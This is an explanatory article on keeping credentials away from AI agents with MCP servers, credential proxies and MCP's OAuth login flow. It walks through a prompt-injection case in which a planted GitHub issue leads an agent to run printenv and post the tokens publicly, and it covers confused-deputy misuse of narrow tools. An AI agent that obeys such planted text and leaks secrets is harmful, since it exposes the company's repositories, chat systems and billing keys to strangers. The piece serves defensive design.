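# MCP servers and credential proxies as security boundaries for AI agents

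## Agents, tools and the credentials they use

MCP servers and credential proxies are programs that sit between an AI agent and the services it uses, such as a code host, a chat system or a database. Both can hold the password, key or token that a service requires, so the agent can use the service without having the secret. An MCP server (MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for such programs) offers the agent a fixed set of operations and carries them out with its own key. A credential proxy lets the agent send an ordinary network request and adds the key after the request has left the agent. The security reason for keeping secrets from the agent is that anyone who can put text in front of it has some chance of steering it, and can then try to take any secret it can read.

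### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or send a message by itself. An agent is a language model in a loop with software that can do those things. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the loop in Codex, the company's coding agent. The software sends the model a prompt containing instructions, the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model then either answers the user or writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names an operation and its inputs. In OpenAI's example, the call is to run `ls`, which lists files, and report the output. The software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of another call.

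The model's context is everything it can read at a given moment. Its size is limited but large, and OpenAI notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, each of which adds text. After a while, much of the context may be web pages, files and messages that nobody at the company running the agent has written or looked at.

Suppose a company has a public repository on GitHub, the code-hosting service. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue there, which is a public post that reports a bug or asks for a feature. The company sets up an agent to read each new issue, label it, and post a summary for staff on Slack, a workplace chat system. The agent does this work with a GitHub token that also gives it access to a private repository, perhaps because an engineer made the token for an earlier job and never narrowed its permissions.

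### Why text can steer it

The company's instructions and the stranger's issue reach the model in the same context. The software can label the issue as outside material, but the labels are also text, and the model may ignore them. A program that queries a database can avoid a similar problem by sending the query and the user's input separately, so that the database never executes the input, but language models have no dependable equivalent.

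In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text where an agent will read it in order to change what the agent does. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes the indirect form, in which the attacker embeds instructions in a document, an email or the output of a tool instead of talking to the agent directly. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) traces several weaknesses to the way an agent reads tool descriptions and retrieved content as trusted context before it writes the inputs for its next call. Developers train models to disregard planted instructions, and attacks often fail, but an attacker can easily try again with different wording.

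### Credentials that work for anyone

Services such as GitHub and Slack decide what to allow by checking a credential sent with each request. The simplest kind is an API key, a long random string that a service gives to a customer and that usually works until somebody cancels it. OAuth, a standard for letting a program act on a user's behalf without the user's password, uses two strings. The program sends an access token with every request, and that token commonly expires after minutes or hours. A refresh token lasts longer, and the program uses it only to obtain new access tokens. A stolen access token is useful only until it expires, but someone who steals a refresh token may be able to keep obtaining new access tokens until the service or the user revokes the refresh token, unless the service also requires proof of which program is asking.

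API keys and most access tokens are bearer credentials, which work for whoever holds them. GitHub checks whether the token is valid and what permissions it carries (its scope), but not whether the request came from the machine or program the company created the token for.

The usual place to store the token is an environment variable, a named text value that the operating system gives to a running program. When that program starts another, the new program receives a copy by default. The company stores the GitHub token under a name like `GITHUB_TOKEN` and does the same for Slack, and each command-line tool the agent runs picks up the value it needs. This takes a minute to set up, but it also lets any command the agent runs read the tokens. The standard command `printenv` prints them all at once and needs no special privileges.

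Suppose a stranger opens an issue that reads like a bug report and ends by asking for the machine's full environment to help reproduce the fault. If the model treats the request as part of its task, it writes a call to run `printenv`. The software runs the command and adds the output, including the access tokens, to the model's context. A second call then sends the output out, either in a comment on the public issue or in a request to a web address that the stranger controls.

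The stranger can then use the GitHub token to copy the private repository from a computer unknown to the company, bypassing the agent's confirmation prompts and logs. If the token also allows writing, the stranger can change the code. The Slack token lets the stranger post to the staff under the agent's name. The message that leaked these tokens also exposes any other secrets in the same environment, such as the API key billed for the model's use.

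Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first built its hosted agent service with everything in one container, an isolated environment on a shared machine. Code written by the model ran next to the credentials. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, "a prompt injection only had to convince Claude to read its own environment", and an attacker who had the credentials could start fresh, unrestricted sessions and hand work to them. Anthropic gives this risk as a reason for its redesign but reports no actual theft, so the example is evidence of how the original design could fail, not of how often it did.

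### The Model Context Protocol

If the token should not be stored where the agent's commands run, another component has to hold it and use it. For many agents that component is an MCP server, although the protocol was originally created to solve a different problem.

Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presented MCP on 25 November 2024 as an open standard for connecting AI assistants to the systems that hold data. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created it at the company, and the first release included ready-made servers for GitHub, Slack, Google Drive, Postgres and other systems. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that before MCP, linking M applications to N tools took up to M × N custom integrations. With a common protocol, each application needs one client and each tool needs one server, so ten applications and twenty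 tools need thirty pieces of software instead of up to two hundred.

In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The existing maintainers kept control of technical decisions, according to the Model Context Protocol's announcement, *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). The Linux Foundation holds the trademarks and told The Stack, a trade publication, that no single member can steer the projects. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put downloads of the protocol's developer kits at more than 400 million a month, up from 97 million in the December announcement. Downloads include those made by automated builds, so they show that the protocol is widely used but not how many agents are running.

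The protocol has three roles. The host is the application that contains the agent. It creates clients, and each client talks to exactly one server. The server offers tools and carries out the calls. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) states as design principles that a server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This keeps the servers separate from each other, but the host brings all their results together in the model's context. Text from the GitHub server can therefore steer a call to the Slack server, even though the two servers never exchange a message.

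The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes a tool as having a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that specifies the inputs it accepts. The client requests the list of tools with `tools/list`, and the model reads the descriptions to choose one for the task. The client then sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and inputs. In the specification's example, `get_weather` takes a location, New York, and returns the temperature and sky conditions as text. A GitHub server for the issue-sorting agent might offer `add_label`, which takes an issue number and a label, and the token appears in neither the call nor the result.

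The MCP specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a tool call. When an agent sorts issues overnight, nobody is available to deny its calls.

The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) defines two standard transports for carrying messages between client and server. With stdio, the client starts the server as a program on the same machine, and the two exchange lines of text through the program's standard input and output. With Streamable HTTP, the client sends each message over the web to a single address. The messages mean the same thing over either transport, but the server's exposure differs. Padilla points out that a local server runs under the user's identity, inherits the user's files and environment, and can't be reached from other networks. A remote server on a public address is open to the internet unless its operator adds an access check.

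The Model Context Protocol has such a check for remote servers, built on OAuth, but it is optional. The protocol recommends that local servers not use it and take credentials from the environment instead. The planted-issue attack took its token from the same kind of place. Whether the agent can read a local server's environment depends on how the host isolates the two programs, which the transport does not determine.

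### What a boundary has to do

Anthropic's deployment guidance for its coding agent, Claude Code, defines a security boundary as something that separates components with different levels of trust. Anthropic adds that a credential outside the agent's boundary stays protected if something goes wrong inside it. For judging particular products, it is more useful to define a security boundary more strictly, as a point that a compromised component cannot cross without passing a check. A line in the agent's instructions that forbids it to reveal the token fails this definition, because the agent would have to enforce the rule after an attacker has steered it. A separate program that the agent can reach only by sending requests may meet the definition, depending on what the program does with them.

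A boundary of this kind can secure four properties, and having one of them does not bring the others along.

- The key stays secret. No attacker obtains a string that works elsewhere.
- The authority is limited. Whoever sends the requests, the key can do only certain things, such as label issues in one repository.
- The caller is correctly identified. The component that uses the key can tell which agent, and which person behind the agent, a request comes from.
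- Use is recorded. Someone can find out afterwards what the key did and for whom.

A token that can only read the public repository has limited authority even if it is exposed in an environment variable. A proxy that hides a token with full access but forwards every request to GitHub keeps the token secret without limiting what callers can do with it. If strangers can send requests to the proxy, it is not identifying its callers either. A log would not prevent any of this, but without one the company cannot tell which repositories a stranger copied. In its enterprise guidance, OpenAI likewise asks security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds. It also looks for clear ways to review or stop higher-risk activity.

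Anthropic puts hiding tokens from the agent ahead of narrowing their permissions. Its engineers call narrow scope an obvious mitigation, but object that it relies on an assumption about what Claude cannot do with a limited token, and Claude keeps getting more capable. The objection is fair when a token is exposed and only its scope limits the damage. It applies equally when an agent never sees the token but can still send requests that carry it, so hiding a token does not remove the need to decide what it may be used for.

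### Five attackers

Which property matters most depends on who is attacking and from where.

1. The author of text the agent reads. This attacker can open an issue, send an email or edit a web page, and controls nothing except words.
2. Hostile code in the sandbox, the restricted environment in which the agent's code runs. Such code has no need to steer the model, because it can read files and variables directly. It may arrive in a software library or in an Agent Skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when a task calls for it. Li and colleagues cite a campaign in July 2026 that passed 1.7 million installations and collected login keys, cloud credentials and package-manager tokens from developers' workstations and build machines.
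3. A hostile server. Gaire and colleagues describe developers who publish deceptive MCP servers or alter a tool's definition after people have installed it. The server receives whatever the agent sends to it, and its descriptions and results go into the model's context.
4. An outsider who can reach a server. Padilla assumes an attacker with no login and no knowledge of the source code who sends requests straight to a public server, without any agent in between. He cites a count by Censys, an internet-scanning company, of more than 21,000 publicly accessible MCP endpoints by May 2026. His own scans in July confirmed 640 production servers, so the larger figure is better read as a rough measure of exposure.
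5. Someone who takes over the intermediary, meaning whichever component holds or adds the credentials. If one proxy serves every agent in a company, this attacker gets the use of every key at once.

### The confused deputy

The stranger with the planted issue does not need to steal anything. Norm Hardy described the general problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using a case from a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The operators had also given the compiler permission to write to files in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The customer had no right to write to that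 file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission, which was valid, and let it overwrite the bills.

A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate access and is led by someone without it to use that access for them. Hardy's compiler acted for both the operators and the customer, and its request to open the file did not indicate whose authority it was using. Keeping the compiler's permission secret would not have helped, since the customer never held it and did not need a copy.

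An intermediary that holds the GitHub token can fail in the same way. Suppose the company moves the token from the environment to a server that will fetch any file the token gives access to. The planted issue can no longer expose the token, but it can still lead the agent to request a file from the private repository. If the server checks only that the request came from the company's own agent, it will return the file.

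## MCP servers that hold the key

The narrower an MCP server's tools are, the more the server limits what an agent can do with its key. A server whose only tool added labels to issues could not carry out the planted request for a private file, even with the same token.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the company moves the token from the agent's environment to an MCP server on a separate machine. The server offers one tool, `create_issue`, which opens an issue in the public repository. A call takes six steps.

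1. The model writes the tool's name and two arguments, a title and a body. It has read the tool's description and input schema, and neither contains the token.
2. The client sends the name and arguments to the server in a `tools/call` message. The client does not have the GitHub token either. If the server requires a login, the client attaches a different token, which works for the server and not for GitHub.
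3. The server checks the arguments. The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to validate every input, control access and limit how often callers use a tool. The server can read the GitHub token, and so can anyone who administers its machine or breaks into it.
4. The server writes a request to GitHub. It fills in the repository's address itself, copies the title and body from the call, and puts the token in a header, one of the labelled lines that accompany a web request.
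5. GitHub reads the token, checks its permissions, opens the issue and sends the server a description of it.
6. The server returns the new issue's number and address, and the client adds them to the model's context. The token has travelled only between the server and GitHub.

The arrangement fails if the developer makes the key one of the tool's arguments, because the model must then have the key in its context to write it into each call. MCP also lets a server mark arguments to be copied into the headers of the client's message, where network equipment can read them. The specification advises developers never to mark passwords, API keys or tokens this way.

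### Narrow and general tools

Tools that share a token can differ greatly in what they let an attacker do with it. Suppose the company keeps its issues in a hosted database, next to a table of customers, and one token gives access to everything the host offers, including account settings and SQL queries.

With `create_issue`, the agent supplies a title and a body, and the server adds one row to the issues table. An attacker who steers the agent can make it file junk issues or copy private text from its context into a public issue. The attacker can't read the customer table or delete anything, although the token would allow both. This restriction holds only if the server sends the title and body separately from the query, so that a crafted title can't change the query.

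A general `http_request` tool takes a method, a web address and a body, and the server attaches the token. The agent can then use every function the token permits, which may include creating a second key and reading it in the reply. If the server attaches the token to requests for any address, the attacker can steal it by having a request sent to their own machine. Restricting the tool to the database host's address stops the token from being sent elsewhere, but the attacker can still use every function the host offers.

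A `run_sql` tool sends its queries to one database, so it does not send the token to someone else's server. Its queries can still copy or delete the customer table. The Model Context Protocol documentation includes a tool of this kind, `execute_sql`, as an example. Its schema requires a region and a query, both as text, so it allows `DROP TABLE customers` as the query.

The server could inspect each query and refuse those that change data, but SQL has many ways to write the same operation, and a filter has to recognize all of them. A more dependable approach is to give the server a different credential, for a database account that can read the issues table and nothing else. The database then enforces the limit on every query. An attacker can do only what both the tools and the credential allow, so if one is broad, the other must be narrow.

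A tool with few arguments can still have broad access. A `get_file` tool that takes only a repository name and a path can reach the private repository unless the server checks the name against a list the company has set. MCP lets a server list only the tools a caller is permitted to use, but hostile code can still call tools that aren't listed, so the server has to check permissions again when each call arrives.

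The number of published servers with narrow tools is unknown. In *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, a survey by the security company Astrix, Skverer (2025) tried to separate sensitive tools from harmless ones by reading the servers' documentation, but concluded that telling them apart requires analyzing the code, and left that to others.

### Local servers

In the six steps, the server was on another machine, but many servers run on the user's own computer. The client starts these servers and communicates with them over stdio, and they read their keys from the environment, as the protocol recommends. In a common setup, the client's configuration file lists the command for starting each server and the environment variables to set. The key is then in that file as plain text, and in the server's environment for as long as the server runs.

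If the server and the agent's shell run under the same user account, the operating system usually won't stop the agent from reading the server's secrets. The agent can print the configuration file with an ordinary command. On Linux, it can usually also use `/proc` to read the environment variables that another program under the same account started with. It can also start its own copy of the server and send it calls that bypass the client's confirmation prompts.

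An agent doesn't need a shell to read a stored key. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives the example of file tools with broad read permission that open `.env` and similar files. If a company installs one local server for GitHub and another for reading files, the file server could read the GitHub server's key from the configuration file.

Moving one key into a server also leaves any other secrets on the machine where they were. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), by GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, examined data from 6,943 computers compromised in the second Shai-Hulud attack, which used software packages to steal credentials. The computers held 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places, an average of about nine copies each. Automated build machines made up 59 per cent of the computers, so better handling of secrets on developers'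 laptops would not have protected most of them.

The smallest useful change is to run the server under a separate account and keep the key in a file that only this account can read. The operating system then blocks the agent's account from reading the file or the server's environment. The client can no longer start the server as an ordinary child process, so an administrator has to run it as a background service or allow the client to run only the exact command that starts the server under the separate account. The protection fails if the agent's account can obtain administrator rights, as it can on a laptop where `sudo` requires no password.

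A background service also needs to check who connects to it, because other programs on the same computer can usually reach a local network port. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends stdio to limit access to the client. For servers that use HTTP, it suggests requiring an access token or using a Unix domain socket, a local connection that file permissions can restrict.

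Containers give the agent and the server different views of the file system and running programs. They help if the agent's container has the project's files but not the client's configuration. Mounting the user's whole home directory in that container removes much of the benefit, as does letting the agent control the container software, which commonly amounts to giving it administrator rights on the host. Containers on one machine also share an operating-system kernel, and a flaw in the kernel can let code cross from one container to another.

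Model Context Protocol guidance recommends running local servers in a sandbox with minimal privileges and restricted access to files and the network. Sandboxing the server protects the user's machine from a malicious or faulty server, but it does not keep the server's key from the agent if the client still reads that key from a file in the user's home directory. To keep the key secret, the company has to restrict the agent or move the key out of its reach.

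If the server runs on a separate machine, the agent shares no files, accounts or kernel with it and can only send it messages. The client may then need a credential for the server, which hostile code on the agent's machine may be able to steal. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* specification requires the server to accept only tokens issued for it and forbids it from passing on any others. A thief can therefore call the server's tools until the stolen token expires, but can't use the token to access GitHub directly.

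### How keys return to the context

A server can store its key safely and still send it to the model by mistake. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes why this is easy to overlook. When a developer marks an ordinary function as a tool, the MCP software packages whatever the function returns and sends it to the client, so a secret can leave the server without any line of code that visibly sends it.

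Error messages are a likely way for the key to leak to the agent. MCP recommends that clients give the model the errors from failed tool calls so it can correct its arguments and try again. If a database connection fails, the error message may include the connection string, which often contains the user name and password. If a web request fails, the message may include the whole request, with the token in its header. A safer server returns its own short message, such as "the repository did not respond", with a reference number, and keeps the details where the agent cannot read them.

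*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that debugging output caused most of the accidental leaks in the Agent Skills it studied. The researchers sampled 17,022 skills from one marketplace and picked out 3,156 whose code or instructions handled credentials suspiciously. They ran these in containers with Claude Code and traceable fake credentials, testing each skill three times on an ordinary task and three times with instructions planted in the material it processed.

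The researchers confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1 per cent of the sample, and judged 437 careless and 83 malicious. The careless skills had 1,371 separate faults, of which 1,007, or 73.5 per cent, exposed information through printed output and similar channels. Typically, a developer had printed a token while testing and never removed the line. One skill for Google Workspace printed both its access token and its refresh token. When a skill's script runs, the agent software adds its printed output to the context, so the model receives output meant only for the developer.

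The result applies only partly to MCP servers. A local server must reserve its standard output for protocol messages, so its debugging text normally goes to a log. The model sees that text only if the client forwards it or the agent opens the log file. Chen and colleagues also studied only one marketplace, and their code analysis did not track secrets after a program copied them to another variable, so they may have missed some leaks.

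Yan and colleagues examined 10,655 servers using software that traces how data moves through source code, and flagged 1,317 of them (12.4 per cent) for leaking credentials or personal data. Most of these, 1,110 servers, wrote secrets to logs or to the screen. One server put its access token in a header and then wrote all its headers to the debug log.

Far fewer servers sent secrets out in tool results or web requests. The rules for these two cases matched 43 and 10 servers, at most half a per cent of the total. Some of these matches are ordinary uses of a key. In one example from the paper, a server puts its Brave Search key in a request header, which is the normal way to send it to the search service. The 12.4 per cent therefore mainly reflects poor logging, and on this evidence the share of servers that return a key to the model is much lower. The researchers checked 200 flagged servers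 by hand and confirmed 192, but because they sampled only flagged servers, the check can't show how many leaks the software missed.

A secret in a log is exposed to any agent that can open the log. An engineer whose server has stopped working may well ask a coding agent to find out why, and the agent will read the log and the configuration file to do so. Developers can avoid exposing secrets this way by logging a key's name instead of its value, and by storing logs and configuration under an account that the agent does not use.

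A secret can also reach the model as a legitimate part of a tool result. If someone has committed a password to the repository, `get_file` will return it with the rest of the file. A database query may return a table of customers' API keys. The server's own token is safe in both cases, but the model receives other secrets. It helps to exclude files and columns known to hold secrets, and to use an output schema, which lists the fields a result must contain. A server that builds its reply from only an issue number and an address won't include a stray header.

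Servers can also search results for secrets and remove them before replying. The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to sanitize their output, and Chen and colleagues recommend that agent software remove recognizable credentials from printed output before it enters the context. A server can easily search for the exact text of its own key. This catches accidental leaks, but an attacker who can run code with access to the key can evade the search by printing the key backwards or in another encoding.

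Some servers deliberately give the model a working credential. MCP servers can't rely on a connection to link one call to the next, so a shopping server might return a basket number for the model to include in its next call. If the server has no login, anyone who knows the number can use the basket, so the number is in effect a bearer token. The specification recommends that it be hard to guess and expire after a limited time. A server with a login should check the caller's permission on every call and use the number only to identify the basket.

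### How servers store keys in practice

Storing keys in plain files became common early. According to Skverer, almost all the sample servers published when MCP appeared used simple, broad credentials that never expired, such as GitHub's classic personal access tokens, and thousands of developers copied the pattern. It had many chances to spread. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* reports that the directory MCP.so listed 714 servers in January 2025 and 16,098 in July. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) gives another reason. Many of the services that people want to connect do not support OAuth, so a long-lived API key is the only choice.

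The best-known figures come from the Astrix survey of October 2025, which found that 88 per cent of servers need credentials, 53 per cent rely on static keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5 per cent use OAuth. It also reported that 79 per cent of API keys pass through environment variables. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for tying agents' logins to hardware, repeats the first three figures as findings from an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers.

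Skverer measured this indirectly, by collecting 5,205 repositories from GitHub and having a language model read each one's README, the page that introduces a project to its users. Nobody examined the code. About 30 per cent of the repositories were not real servers, and he puts the rest at roughly 19 per cent of an estimated 20,000, which would be about 3,800 servers. The search also favoured popular projects. Astrix had a commercial interest in the problem, since it sells credential management and released a tool for MCP servers along with the survey, but Skverer is open about the weaknesses of his data.

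He considers the 88 per cent probably inaccurate, because the language model was often wrong about whether a server needed a credential. Another 26.4 per cent of servers mentioned credentials of a kind the model could not identify. Static credentials account for about 86 per cent of the rest, so they clearly predominate, but the exact share is uncertain. The 79 per cent applies only to API keys, and the model could not reliably distinguish configuration files from environment variables, because the files usually set the variables.

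An MCP server on a separate machine can read its key from an environment variable without exposing the key to the agent. But if the server runs locally under the user's account, any command the agent runs can read that variable too. The survey did not record where servers ran or what else the agent could do there, so it can't show how many keys agents could read.

Astrix's MCP Secret Wrapper fetches the key from Amazon's secret store when a server starts and places it in the server's environment. This keeps the key out of the configuration file and any backup or repository that copies it. Skverer claims that the tool leaves no exposed secrets on the machine, but an agent running under the same account as the server may be able to read the key from the server's environment. The machine also needs permission to fetch the key, and the agent may be able to use that permission itself.

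In *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026), GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 still worked. It partly blames popular setup guides that tell users to write keys into configuration files or command lines. Google API keys were the most common working secrets, at 19.2 per cent, followed by PostgreSQL connection strings at 14 per cent. Anyone who finds a working connection string can bypass the MCP server's tools, however narrow, and query the database directly if its network accepts outside connections.

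Such keys can stay valid for years. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, which came from all kinds of software, and more than 64 per cent still worked.

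## How a client proves its right to use a remote server

An MCP server on a separate machine keeps its key away from the agent, but it must also restrict who can call it. If it accepts calls from anyone, a stranger who finds its address can use the key without seeing it. For servers reached over HTTP, the Model Context Protocol has a login procedure based on OAuth, which gives the client a token that should work only at that server.

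In OAuth terms, the MCP server is a resource server, a service that accepts access tokens. The authorization server is the login service that signs users in, lets them choose what to allow, and issues the tokens. It may be part of the MCP server or a separate service, and one company login service can handle logins for many MCP servers.

Suppose an employee connects the agent to the issue server at `https://issues.example.com`, and the company's login service is at `https://login.example.com`. The steps below follow the Model Context Protocol specification of 28 July 2026. The client software carries out every step except the sign-in, so the model does not need to read the codes or tokens.

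### Finding the login service

The client first sends an ordinary MCP request without a token. The server refuses it with status code 401, which means the client has to log in. An outsider who has found the server's address gets the same refusal, which is the main protection this step gives. The response's `WWW-Authenticate` header gives the address of a document about the server and should list the permissions the client needs.

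The protected resource metadata document names the authorization servers whose tokens the MCP server accepts, so nobody has to configure each client by hand. The OAuth standard for this document requires the client to discard it if the server address it lists differs from the address the client contacted. A hostile server therefore can't pass off another server's document as its own. But its own document can still name any authorization server, including the company's real one or one that the attacker runs.

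The client then fetches the authorization server metadata from the login service. This document gives the addresses of the login page and the token endpoint, where the client will later collect its token. It also states the service's issuer, a web address that serves as its name. The client has to check that the issuer matches the address it used to look up the document. Otherwise an attacker could publish metadata that lists `https://login.example.com` as the issuer but gives the attacker's own token endpoint.

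### Registering the client

The login service needs to know the program's client ID, which identifies it, and its redirect URI, the address where the service sends the user's browser after sign-in. There are three ways to register them.

- With pre-registration, an administrator enters the client's details at the login service in advance. The client receives an ID and often a client secret, which is a password for the program itself.
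- With a Client ID Metadata Document, the developer publishes a description of the client on the web and uses its address as the client ID. The login service fetches the description and reads the redirect URIs from it. The specification recommends that login services and clients support this method.
- With Dynamic Client Registration, the client sends its own details to the login service and receives an ID in reply. The July 2026 revision deprecates this method and keeps it only for login services that do not support metadata documents.

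Registration protects the result of the sign-in because the login service must check that the redirect URI in each request exactly matches the registered one. An attacker therefore can't alter a genuine client's login link to send the browser elsewhere after sign-in. Dynamic registration weakens this protection, because an attacker can register a new client with a familiar name and their own redirect URI. According to EconoTimes' *Open OAuth Dynamic Client Registration in MCP Servers*, the security company Salt Labs found weaknesses around open registration at a social platform, a payments company and a cloud collaboration service, and warned that they could have led to account takeovers.

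A metadata document ties the client to a web domain, so an attacker would have to control that domain to impersonate the client. This protection is weaker for programs on the user's own computer, which receive the login result at `localhost`, an address that means "this machine". Another local program may be able to listen there instead. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* says that metadata documents can't prevent this by themselves and recommends that login services show an extra warning.

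### Signing in

Before opening the browser, the client prepares to receive an authorization code from the login service. The client will exchange this short-lived string for a token. The code travels through the browser, where other programs or logs may capture it.

Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE) makes a captured code useless on its own. The client generates a long random string, the verifier, and computes

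`challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(verifier))`

SHA-256 is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and BASE64URL writes the hash in characters that can go in a web address. The client sends the challenge through the browser and keeps the verifier, which it must later present along with the code. The login service then repeats the calculation on the verifier and checks that the result matches the challenge. A thief who has only the code cannot supply the verifier. If the login service's metadata does not declare support for PKCE, the client must not continue the login.

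The client also adds a `resource` parameter, here `https://issues.example.com`, to identify the server where it will use the token. It must send this parameter even if the login service ignores it. The client also sends `state`, a random string that the login service should return unchanged with the code. If `state` is missing or different, the client should discard the response, because an attacker may have sent the user's browser to the client to complete a login the user never began.

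The browser now opens the login page. The user signs in there, so the client never sees the password. On the same page, the user decides whether to grant the permissions the client requests. Cloudflare's *Securing MCP servers* requires the page to show the client's name, the permissions and the hostname that will receive the tokens. Consent protects against a client that has registered itself under a familiar name, but only if the page appears and the user reads it. Some servers have let an attacker's client skip the page by reusing an approval the user gave earlier.

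### Checking the issuer and collecting the token

After the user approves, the browser returns to the client with the authorization code. The client must make sure it sends the code to the service that issued it.

In a mix-up attack, the same client also uses another MCP server, whose login service an attacker controls. When the user starts to sign in there, the attacker redirects the browser to the company's genuine login page. The user approves, and the company's login service returns a code. The client treats the code as coming from the attacker's service and sends it there. PKCE doesn't help, because the client sends the verifier along with the code.

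To prevent it, the client records the expected issuer before opening the browser. The login service should return its own issuer in a parameter called `iss`, and the client must check that the two strings match exactly before it sends the code anywhere. In the example, the client recorded the attacker's issuer but receives `https://login.example.com`, so it stops. If the comparison fails, the client must not display any error message contained in the response.

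If the login service's metadata indicates that responses include an `iss` value and none arrives, the client must reject the response. If the metadata doesn't indicate this and no value arrives, the client proceeds without this check's protection. The Model Context Protocol specification adds that comparing `iss` with the recorded issuer gives no protection if the recorded issuer came from an unvalidated source.

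The client then sends the code, the verifier and the `resource` value directly to the token endpoint and receives an access token and possibly a refresh token. For clients that cannot store a secret securely, such as a program on a user's laptop, the login service must replace the refresh token each time the client uses it, so a stolen copy of a used token should no longer work.

The client sends the access token in an `Authorization` header with every call. It must not put the token in the web address, since servers and browsers routinely log addresses. The MCP server checks that the token is valid, unexpired and meant for this server, and that it carries the permission the tool needs. These checks link the call to a login, and usually to a user, but they can't distinguish a call the user asked for from one a planted issue provoked, because both carry the same valid token.

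### Two tokens and two services

The client's token lets it use the issue server, but the server needs a GitHub token to open an issue. Under the specification, the two tokens are separate. The MCP server acts as a client of the upstream service, whose own authorization server issues the second token.

This separation keeps a stolen client token from working at GitHub. The company can also withdraw one person's access to the issue server without replacing the GitHub token.

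Even with two tokens, the server may act upstream with shared permissions or with each user's own. If it uses one GitHub token for everyone, all requests reach GitHub from the same account, so the MCP server alone has to enforce differences in users' permissions. If it uses a separate token for each user, GitHub can apply that user's permissions, but the server has more secrets to protect.

The arrangement also gives developers more ways to make mistakes. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* describes MCP servers that issue tokens to their own clients while logging in upstream under one shared client ID. These servers must match two separate logins to the right user and client, and several failed to.

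### Checking the audience

A token's audience is the service that should accept it. Suppose the company runs a second MCP server at `https://payroll.example.com`, which trusts the same login service. The staff member's token for the issue server contains these values:

- issuer: `https://login.example.com`
- audience: `https://issues.example.com`
- scope: `records:read`

An attacker breaks into the issue server, copies the token from an incoming call and sends it to the payroll server. The token has a valid signature from the login service, has not expired and carries `records:read`, a permission the payroll server recognizes. If the payroll server checks nothing else, it returns salary records. If it also checks the token's audience, which is the issue server's address instead of its own, it rejects the request with a 401 error.

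The same check protects against a server that was hostile from the start. Suppose the staff member connects to a useful-looking server at `https://tools.example.net`, whose metadata lists the company's real login service. The client requests a token with `resource=https://tools.example.net`, so the hostile server receives a token with that address as its audience, which the payroll server will refuse.

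The login service must issue each token for the right server, and the receiving server must check that the token was issued for it. The first step failed in FastMCP, a software library for building MCP servers. GitHub's *FastMCP OAuth Proxy token reuse across MCP servers* (2026), a security advisory from March, reports that the library's OAuth component ignored the client's `resource` value and issued tokens for a base address from its own configuration. Servers that shared the address could therefore accept each other's tokens, even if each checked the audience correctly.

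### What breaks when a server forwards the client's token

The protocol forbids token passthrough, in which the client is given a GitHub token and the MCP server passes it along to GitHub, even though this would be simpler.

If the `create_issue` server forwards tokens anyway, the client stores a credential that GitHub accepts. Hostile code that steals this credential can call GitHub directly and is no longer limited to the server's single tool. It also avoids any call limits, argument checks and monitoring at the server. The company moved the key to prevent this exposure, and forwarding tokens brings it back.

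Passthrough also makes logs less reliable. The MCP server may be unable to read a token that GitHub issued, so it can't reliably tell clients apart. GitHub's logs may attribute the request to the wrong source. According to Model Context Protocol guidance, someone with a stolen token can use a passthrough server to steal data, and if several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can get into the others.

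Separate tokens are useful even when the server is only a relay and adds no restrictions worth protecting. According to the guidance, a relay may need restrictions later, and they are easier to add if the tokens are separate from the start. The stronger reason is that the company gains nothing from having an intermediary if every client still has the upstream credential.

### Scopes and the growing token

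A token's audience limits where it works, and its scopes limit what it can do there. The MCP server should name the scopes it needs in the 401 response. If it names none, the client requests every scope listed in the server's metadata, so a developer who lists every supported scope there will hand out powerful tokens by default. The guidance recommends starting with a small set of scopes for low-risk operations and adding more when a task needs them.

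A client obtains additional scopes through step-up authorization. Suppose a staff member connects with `issues:read`, and the agent later tries to add a label. The server refuses with status 403 and the error `insufficient_scope`, and lists the missing scope, `issues:write`. The client requests a new token from the login service, the user approves, and the client repeats the call. The client should limit its retries and treat continued refusal as final.

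The new request must not lose the earlier permission. The server's refusal lists only what the current operation needs, so the client combines it with everything it requested before:

`new request = earlier scopes ∪ newly required scopes`

When a client needs a new permission, it requests that permission along with the ones it already has, a rule the July 2026 revision makes explicit. For example, if a client has `issues:read` and `issues:write` and the agent then needs to change a repository setting, the client asks for `issues:read`, `issues:write` and `repo:settings` together. Otherwise, the client could replace one permission with another and have to log in again each time the agent changed task.

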